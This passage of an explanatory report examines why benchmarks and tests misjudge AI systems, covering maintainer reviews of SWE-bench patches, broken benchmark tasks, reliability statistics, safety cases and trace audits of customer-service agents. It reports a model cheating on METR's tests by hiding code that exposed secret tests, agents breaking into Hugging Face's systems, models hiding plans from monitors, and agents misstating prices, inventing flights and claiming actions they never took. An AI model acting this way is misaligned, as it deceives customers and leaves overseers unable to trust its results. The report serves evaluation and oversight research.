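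Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but that conclusion depends on their assumption that λ is above zero, and the loss may be slight if λ is small. They claim only that a model behaves as if it maximised such a formula, not that it actually does. They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because the number of pairs of tools that can interact grows much faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so a developer who writes a fixed number of checks per tool covers a shrinking share of the combinations. This assumes that each combination needs its own check, but a single comparison of the final database can catch many bad combinations at once.

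The analogy breaks down because effort and reward are different for a worker and a model. A worker has her own wants, has to be persuaded to work hard, and can leave, whereas a model's goal comes from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this a "seemingly critical difference". They argue that a conflict still arises once training has begun on a reward that differs from what the designer wants. They seem right about the direction of the distortion, but the figures in the table don't apply to models. The surplus falls to zero at b = 2 because extra exertion is a burden on the worker, and a model's training has no obvious equivalent. Training too hard on a narrow reward uses more computing time and can make the model worse in other ways.

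The remedies for managers and AI models also differ. Chaigneau (2026) shows in a theoretical model that firms do best to hire managers who already care about the poorly measured parts of the job, and can then pay strong bonuses on the rest. This works because a bonus changes what a manager does without changing her preferences, whereas training changes the AI model itself. If a developer starts with a model that takes care over documentation and then rewards it only for passing tests, the training could weaken the care that the developer was relying on.

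### How many passing patches would maintainers accept?

The theory gives no estimate of how large the gap is in practice. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR published a fairly direct measurement for code. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real problem reports, or issues, in 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the existing code and writes a patch, which a program then checks with tests the model hasn't seen.

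METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without being told who or what had written them. For each patch, they said whether they would merge it or ask for changes. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

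People disagree about code, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores from the automated tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than those from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR summarizes the result as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

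The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It remained under a more lenient standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

Maintainers gave several reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to detect. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem, which the tests should have caught.

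METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they would normally have. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% baseline too high and the adjusted scores too low. But METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the AI patches to succeed.

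METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The evidence on trends is weaker. Merge rates rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is only marginally significant. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

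### Graders err in both directions

METR's maintainers mostly read patches that had passed, so they could find *false passes*, outputs that a grader accepts although they don't meet the real standard. Examining failures reveals the opposite error, in which a grader rejects outputs that do meet it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks in the same benchmark, chosen from those that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of the tasks.

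In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task called for a program to read Python type hints, and its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned. A model that solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't part of the request. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three faults.

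These percentages apply only to the 138 audited tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, and that human engineers identified 249 in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

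This audit found that some tests were too strict and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The human engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The pass rate is itself suspicious, because if 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to suit a strict test, but others probably aren't.

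Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose a model truly solves a share s of tasks, the grader wrongly fails a share u of its good solutions, and it wrongly passes a share v of its bad ones. The measured score is

m = s(1 − u) + (1 − s)v.

Suppose 60% of solutions are correct (s = 0.6), and the test fails 10% of the correct ones (u = 0.1) and passes 15% of the incorrect ones (v = 0.15). The score is then 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6. This matches the true share of correct solutions, but one in ten of the solutions that pass is wrong, and a customer could receive one of them.

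### When people and models work on the score

The errors described so far would occur even if nobody tried to exploit them. Optimisation makes them more common because it searches for whatever scores well. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways this happens. In the *regressional* form, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In the *extremal* form, the usual relationship between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme values. In the *causal* form, someone changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, such as the length of an answer. In the *adversarial* form, someone deliberately games the measure.

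In a well-known human case, the government set English ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) describe services whose recorded response times bunched just under eight minutes, which suggested that staff had adjusted some of the records. A cut-off like this gives no credit for reaching a patient in four minutes instead of seven, and no reason to hurry after eight minutes. Gibbons describes a similar effect at the food company Heinz, where division managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm.

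Targets don't always have this effect. Gibbons also cites a study of a firm that installed car windscreens, where output rose after the firm started paying workers for each windscreen they installed. He regards this case as an exception and adds that few jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not account for adversarial gaming because the models it studied were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for models capable of it. By June 2026, gaming was serious enough to spoil an attempt by METR (2026) to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some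 intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
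| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

Counting a run that cheated as a failure can understate what the model is able to do, because the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for solving a task that it avoided. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

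METR could apply its usual rule only to the cheating it detected, so even the lowest estimate depends on someone having examined how the model got its results. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tasks the model has already seen

A metric can mislead even with a perfect grader and a model that doesn't cheat, if the test differs from the real work. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are old problems with published solutions, and developers train models on much of the public internet, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or instructions. Given only a task's identification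 number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of the task, including the exact change to the code.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the instructions didn't mention, but the model's reasoning mentioned that the real project had added it in a later version. Such memorized details don't help with a newly reported fault, which nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The company also has a commercial interest in which tests people trust. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better.

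Sometimes a model can find the solution during the test itself. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes. In METR's 2025 experiment, several agents found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

Test conditions can also change how a system behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, reduced their emissions only in the laboratory. And a test can be harder than real use. The agents in METR's study could not respond to a maintainer's comments, so a team that lets an agent revise its work may get better results than those in the study.

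### Can a flawed metric still rank systems?

A buyer choosing between coding agents that score 70% and 60% may not care whether both scores are inflated, as long as the better agent scores higher. METR accepts this use of benchmarks, saying that its study doesn't show that they are uninformative or that nobody should use them to compare models.

The formula for grader errors shows when the reply works. Rearranged, it is

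m = v + s(1 − u − v).

If the grader's error rates, u and v, are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, a higher true success rate always gives a higher measured score. The grader can therefore be wrong quite often without changing the ranking, but its errors shrink the differences between systems. With u = 0.1 and v = 0.3, a true gap of 10 points becomes a measured gap of 6, so the buyer needs more test cases to distinguish it from chance.

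The ranking of systems can change when the metric's error rate differs between them. One model may have seen more of the tasks in training, cheat more often, or write worse code that still passes. In a possible example from METR's study, GPT-5 came second of five models, with a time horizon of 39 minutes, when METR used the automated tests. When METR used the maintainers' decisions, GPT-5 fell to about 2 minutes, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the bottom. METR also found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which would explain the fall. But these time horizons are very uncertain, and METR regards as firm only the general finding that the automated tests overstate performance.

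GPT-5.6 Sol's position is equally unstable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos if cheating counts as failure, but the model's estimate is more than twenty times higher if cheating counts as success.

Rankings are also less trustworthy among the top scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing high scores does little harm. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores come mainly from large errors, and among them a higher score can even go with lower quality. A developer who generates thousands of candidate solutions and keeps the one with the best score is selecting from these top scores. The same score might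 be a good guide to which of five ordinary candidates is best.

A metric that ranked systems well last year may stop doing so once developers train for it, since they won't all train for it equally. An overseer can check for this by having experts grade a sample of each system's passes and failures, then comparing how often the metric was wrong for each system.

A software team can use a correct ranking to choose which agent to buy, but to decide whether that agent should merge code without review, the team needs to know how often its patches that pass the tests are actually good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in METR's comparison under both standards, but its time horizon was about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers.

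## What if failures are too rare or appear too late to count?

A software team that reviews a sample of its coding agent's patches will soon find enough bad ones to estimate an error rate. Other failures are so rare that even a long test may contain none. An airline might run its refund agent through 1,000 test conversations and never see it pay an impostor. That result limits how high the failure rate is likely to be, but doesn't show that it is zero.

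### The rule of three

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean conversations, the airline's upper bound is 0.3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean conversations. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the agent was likely to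 be before the test.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the airline would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. Good systems will often fail at least once during the test. An agent that fails on average once in 20,000 conversations has half the failure rate the airline allows, but its chance of completing 30,000 without a failure is e^−1.5, or 22%. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 285,000 conversations.

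### What weakens a clean record

The formula assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Trials from a test set are often not independent either. Suppose the airline's developers write 300 scenarios and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the agent handles all versions of a scenario in the same way, the 30,000 conversations contain only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

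The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose one real request in 1,000 involves a booking split between two airlines, the test set has no such bookings, and the agent gets half of them wrong. It will fail on one in 2,000 real requests because of these bookings, however many test conversations it passes. Fraudsters raise the failure rate because they look for requests the agent handles badly and repeat them.

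OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not captured. They appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access, then built tests from these incidents. It now advises that tests match real use in the mix of tasks and the length of runs.

A failure can be too rare to show up in testing and still happen many times in use, even if the test is perfectly representative. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer raises this problem in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000 runs, but ten million runs will produce about 100 such failures.

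If the airline replaces the model after 30,000 clean conversations and runs 500 on the new version, the new record alone supports an upper bound of only 0.6% on the failure rate. To use the old evidence as well, the airline has to argue that the update didn't affect the relevant behaviour. That argument depends on what the developer changed and how, which a process audit would examine.

### One failure in a billion hours

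Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

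In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One was to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the record of faults found and fixed. Butler and Finelli showed that these models still need far too much testing when the required failure rate is this low.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions produce. Suppose there are three versions, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers make similar mistakes, especially on the hardest inputs, so the versions may fail together much more often. Measuring how often they fail together would take as much testing as measuring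 the whole system's reliability. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at these levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking what an assessor should believe after a clean test. If the assessor begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

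t / (t + s).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of running another 10,000 without one. If this evidence makes an assessor confident that the system will run for a billion hours without failing, the assessor must have been nearly confident of that before the test began.

### Rules for writing the software

Aviation authorities relied on required development procedures instead. DO-178B, the standard for aircraft software that US regulators adopted in the 1990s, sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do, and requires more evidence at the higher levels. The developer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the design, control changes and keep records of all this for the authority. The standard doesn't require the developer to demonstrate a failure rate for the program.

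At the highest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose software permits reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled the lever (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the landing gear is carrying weight (C). Four tests are enough to show this for all three conditions.

| Lever pulled (A) | Wheels spinning (B) | Weight on gear (C) | Reverse thrust allowed? |
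|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows isolate A, the first and third isolate B, and the last two isolate C. Comparing them would reveal that a programmer had left out one of the conditions, but not that the rule itself was wrong, for example because it didn't consider a wet runway on which the wheels slide without spinning.

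Regulators knew that these procedures left some doubt. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* (1991) reported that Britain's aviation authority had admitted it could not fully verify that the Airbus A320's software was free of errors, but the aircraft still flew.

### When the crashes became countable

Self-driving cars had the same problem at first, but enough of them now drive on public roads that some of their failures can be counted. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States.

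| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate a similar rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The figures in the third column again come from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety through test driving alone before selling them. That left regulators to approve vehicles on other evidence.

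By January 2025, the taxi company Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead. Across 25.3 million miles, they found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers would have produced.

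Waymo employees wrote the 2025 study, although it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The figures for human drivers are less certain than Waymo's because people don't report every crash to the police and researchers have to estimate the rest. Insurance claims avoid that problem but miss crashes in which nobody claimed against the driver. Both studies pool several versions of the software, and their results apply to the places and conditions where Waymo chose to operate.

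The mileage was also still too low to measure the death rate well. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so zero or one death would be unsurprising whether the cars were much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they can serve as an early sign of changes in the death rate if the same improvements prevent both.

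Failures are easier to count for self-driving cars than for most AI agents. A crash is usually obvious, US rules require companies to report many crashes, and human drivers' crash rate provides a comparison. For an AI agent that issues refunds, nobody has a similar national figure for how often human clerks refund an impostor.

### When results come too late

Some failures are common enough to count, but they take years to appear or their causes are hard to separate. Hospitals have long had this problem. In *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), Jonathan Mant notes that two hospitals' results can differ because of the patients they treat, how they collect data, or chance, as well as the quality of care. Nutrition, poverty and lifestyle also affect health. He considers process measures more sensitive to differences in quality, but says outcomes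 are of greater interest in themselves and can reflect every aspect of care.

The difference in sensitivity can be very large. Suppose a drug reduces the death rate after a heart attack from 12% to 9%. Hospital A gives it to 90% of the patients who should have it, and hospital B to 70%. If the hospitals are otherwise identical, their death rates will be

A: 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 12% = 9.3%

B: 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 12% = 9.9%.

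To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an inspector needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients from each hospital. Comparing prescriptions takes about 60 patients per hospital, and comparing deaths takes about 38,000. The gap of 20 percentage points in treatment has become a gap of 0.6 points in deaths, and the sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap.

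*Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) made this kind of comparison for the hospital treatment of heart attacks. A commentary in the *British Medical Journal*, *Assessing the quality of care*, agreed that process measures can quickly reveal small but significant departures from good practice and show a hospital what to change. But it warned that these measures are valuable only when research supports the process, as it did for clot-dissolving drugs. Much of health care lacked that support.

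An overseer could use the same method on an AI system that advises patients with diabetes. The overseer could check how often the system recommends a drug that trials have shown to protect the kidneys, instead of waiting ten years to count kidney failures. This works only for the parts of the advice that such trials support, because nobody yet knows which steps to count in a novel treatment plan.

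### Does following a procedure make software reliable?

The evidence for aircraft software development rules is much weaker than the evidence for heart-attack drugs. In 2007, the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* found little evidence linking compliance with particular standards to the reliability of the finished software. For example, testing every decision in a large program the way the four-row test checks reverse thrust is very expensive, and studies had not established by then how much it helps.

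Airliner software has rarely caused accidents, and the standards may be part of the reason. The record doesn't show how much they helped, because aircraft makers also employ cautious engineers, reuse old designs and investigate accidents thoroughly. Procedures can also leave a bad requirement in place. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the software worked as specified, repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

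A developer can carry out every step that a standard requires and still have no way to calculate whether the program will fail once in a million hours or once in a billion. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives an example of the resulting difficulty from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

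Process evidence could still help if assessors could estimate its strength. Suppose that careful development gives a program a 50% chance of having no dangerous fault, and that a program with such a fault fails on average once in 1,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the program has the fault drops from 50% to about 5%. If better development had raised the initial chance of having no fault to 90%, the same test would leave only about a 0.6% chance of a fault. The calculation is easy, but assessors would have to justify the 50% and the 90%. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini list "injecting some rigour" into the use of process evidence among the field's main research needs.

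### The safety case

Since neither kind of evidence is enough on its own, some industries ask developers to explain how the two fit together. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

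In a safety case for the refund agent, the airline might claim that the agent will pay the wrong person less than once in 10,000 requests. As evidence, it could show that the booking software blocks any refund until an identity check succeeds. The airline would also include records of attempts to get past the block, results from 30,000 test conversations, and a comparison of those tests with real requests. A reviewer can then challenge a specific part of the case, for example by showing that someone with a stolen email account can pass the identity check. The airline couldn't answer that objection by citing the number of tests if none of them involved a stolen account.

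When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was planning its work on safety cases, it wrote that existing models could not cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Developers of the most capable models could then rely on tests showing that a model lacked the necessary abilities. Once a model has those abilities, its developer needs evidence that it won't use them or that something will stop it.

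In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. During a test two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. There are far too few such training runs to establish a failure rate by counting. Even ten runs without a failure would leave a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. That bound also assumes the runs are alike, but each one may produce a more capable model.

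Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that developers would have to document how they keep training from rewarding bad behaviour, how they confine the model, and how they monitor it. Another member of the team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, and the training team would have to reply. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, and auditors would get enough access to check the claims.

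The dissent partly answers the criticism in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages them to reason towards the answer they want. It would be a stronger answer if the dissenter didn't work for the company that wants to continue training.

OpenAI acknowledges gaps in the proposal. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models, which makes safety harder to argue for than with an aircraft or a reactor. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the list far better than current practice, but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for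 a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would give overseers more events to count, since attempts should be more common than successful escapes.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs applies here too. If a sandbox fails once in 1,000 attempts and a monitor misses one escape in 100, the two together fail once in 100,000 attempts only if their failures are independent. A model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be better than most at hiding its plans from the monitor.

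OpenAI also signed agreements that month with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can test the second claim by running many trials and the third by searching records of use. To check the first, it has to read the training data and reward signals, because a model that has learned to behave well only under observation could pass every trial.

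## What does an audit of an agent's actions reveal that its results do not?

A corrupt success, in which an agent breaks a mandatory rule while reaching the right result, usually leaves evidence in the trace. To find that evidence, an auditor has to compare the trace's entries with one another as well as with the rules.

### A trace audit of one refund

Suppose another customer with insurance asks the airline's refund agent to cancel an economy seat because she has flu. The auditor first sorts the trace into reads, writes and messages. For each read, the auditor keeps what the software returned at the time, because the database may have changed by the time of the audit.

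| Step | Type | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | The agent finds the customer's account by email address. |
| 2 | Read | The agent opens the reservation. The software returns an economy fare of $240, with insurance. |
| 3 | Message | The agent asks why she wants to cancel, and she explains that she is ill. |
| 4 | Message | The agent says that her insurance covers cancellation for any reason, promises a refund of $420 and asks her to confirm. She agrees. |
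| 5 | Write | The agent cancels the reservation, and the software refunds $240. |
| 6 | Message | The agent says that it has cancelled the booking and emailed her a receipt. |

The agent cancelled the right booking and the software refunded the right sum, so a check of the final database finds nothing wrong. Cao and colleagues use four checks to compare what an agent saw, said and did, both with each other and with the policy.

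| Check | What the auditor compares | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the rules | Pass. It identified her, established a valid reason and got a yes before cancelling. |
| Policy faithfulness | Its statements about the rules with their text | Fail. The insurance covers only health and weather. |
| Data faithfulness | Its statements of fact with what its tools returned | Fail. It said $420, and the fare was $240. |
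| Execution consistency | Its claims about its actions with the tool calls it made | Fail. It never sent an email. |

The verdict on policy compliance is debatable, because the policy requires the customer's consent to the actual details and she agreed to a refund of $420. The false statements could also cause harm later. She may complain about the missing $180, or cancel her next trip because of a meeting and find that the insurance doesn't cover it.

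A run passes a check only if every relevant step in it passes, so even a fairly accurate agent can fail often. If an agent makes ten statements in a conversation and has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, it will make at least one mistake in about 26% of conversations.

### How many successes were corrupt?

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged each run, using the policy, the expected solution and the whole transcript to identify the turn where any failure occurred.

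To the four checks they added two about service: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't. Each check scores 1 or 0, and

gated success = task success × the product of the six checks.

A successful run that fails even one check therefore scores 0. The last two columns of the table give pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed.

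| Model and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Share of successes judged corrupt | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

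A shop choosing between Kimi and Mistral on the ordinary success rate would pick Mistral, which leads by 7 points, but Kimi leads by 11 points on the gated rate. GPT-5 comes first on both measures, and the order in the airline domain doesn't change.

Some of the corrupt runs passed the benchmark and would also have looked good to the customer. In the airline domain, Mistral passed the check on answering questions in 99% of its runs, but it reported data accurately in only 45%. In runs counted as successful, it quoted one customer a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542, and told another about a flight it had made up.

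Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 pm when the software had returned 11 pm. The agent booked the correct flight, so the run earned full marks, but the customer could have waited six hours at the airport.

In one of GPT-5's runs, the agent made the false statement to an employee instead. A customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to an employee with a note that called her a Gold member. The task required the agent only to look up the profile and leave the database unchanged, so it received full marks. An employee who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't due.

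The models also tended to make different mistakes. Among the violations in successful airline runs, the most common type for GPT-5 was breaking the rules (35%), for Kimi misstating them (48%), and for Mistral misreporting data (28%). GPT-5 also repeatedly agreed to do something and then never made the tool call. Cao and colleagues recommend tailoring safeguards to each model. An airline using Mistral might have its software insert prices into messages automatically, while one using GPT-5 might check that a tool call follows each promise.

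Reading the traces also uncovered faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 refused, as the policy required, and offered to book her a new flight. The program playing the customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. The run earned full marks because the database hadn't changed. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, it would have scored zero. The agent had made a real mistake earlier in the conversation, when it tried to transfer her to a human after she had refused.

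### Can GPT-5 judge GPT-5?

A model that misreads a rule while serving a customer may misread it the same way when judging the conversation. GPT-5 could therefore miss its own violations more often than those of other models.

Cao and colleagues tested the judge in three ways. When the judge flagged an unnecessary or forbidden action, a program compared the agent's actions with the expected ones and found an extra action in 215 of 238 cases. For other types of error, the researchers reviewed a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments and agreed with 134. They also read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124. The false alarms included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims and mistaking a refusal for an approval.

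Removing the false alarms lowers the share of corrupt airline successes only slightly, from 27% to 25% for GPT-5, from 38% to 35% for Kimi and from 78% to 74% for Mistral. The manual review is therefore good evidence that most of the flags were right. It isn't evidence about violations that the judge missed, because the judge had flagged all 131 reviewed runs. The reviewers also knew that the runs had been flagged, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge.

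Violations the judge missed could change the comparison between GPT-5 and Kimi. Out of every 100 successful airline runs by GPT-5, the judge flagged about 27 and passed 73. If 10 of those 73 contained a violation, and the judge missed none of Kimi's, both models would have the same share of corrupt successes. It would take more missed violations to erase GPT-5's lead in gated success. In the airline domain, the judge would need to have missed a violation in about a third of the GPT-5 successes it passed, and none in Kimi's. Having people read a random sample of the unflagged runs, or using a judge from another developer, would show whether missed violations are a serious problem.

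### Which violations should count?

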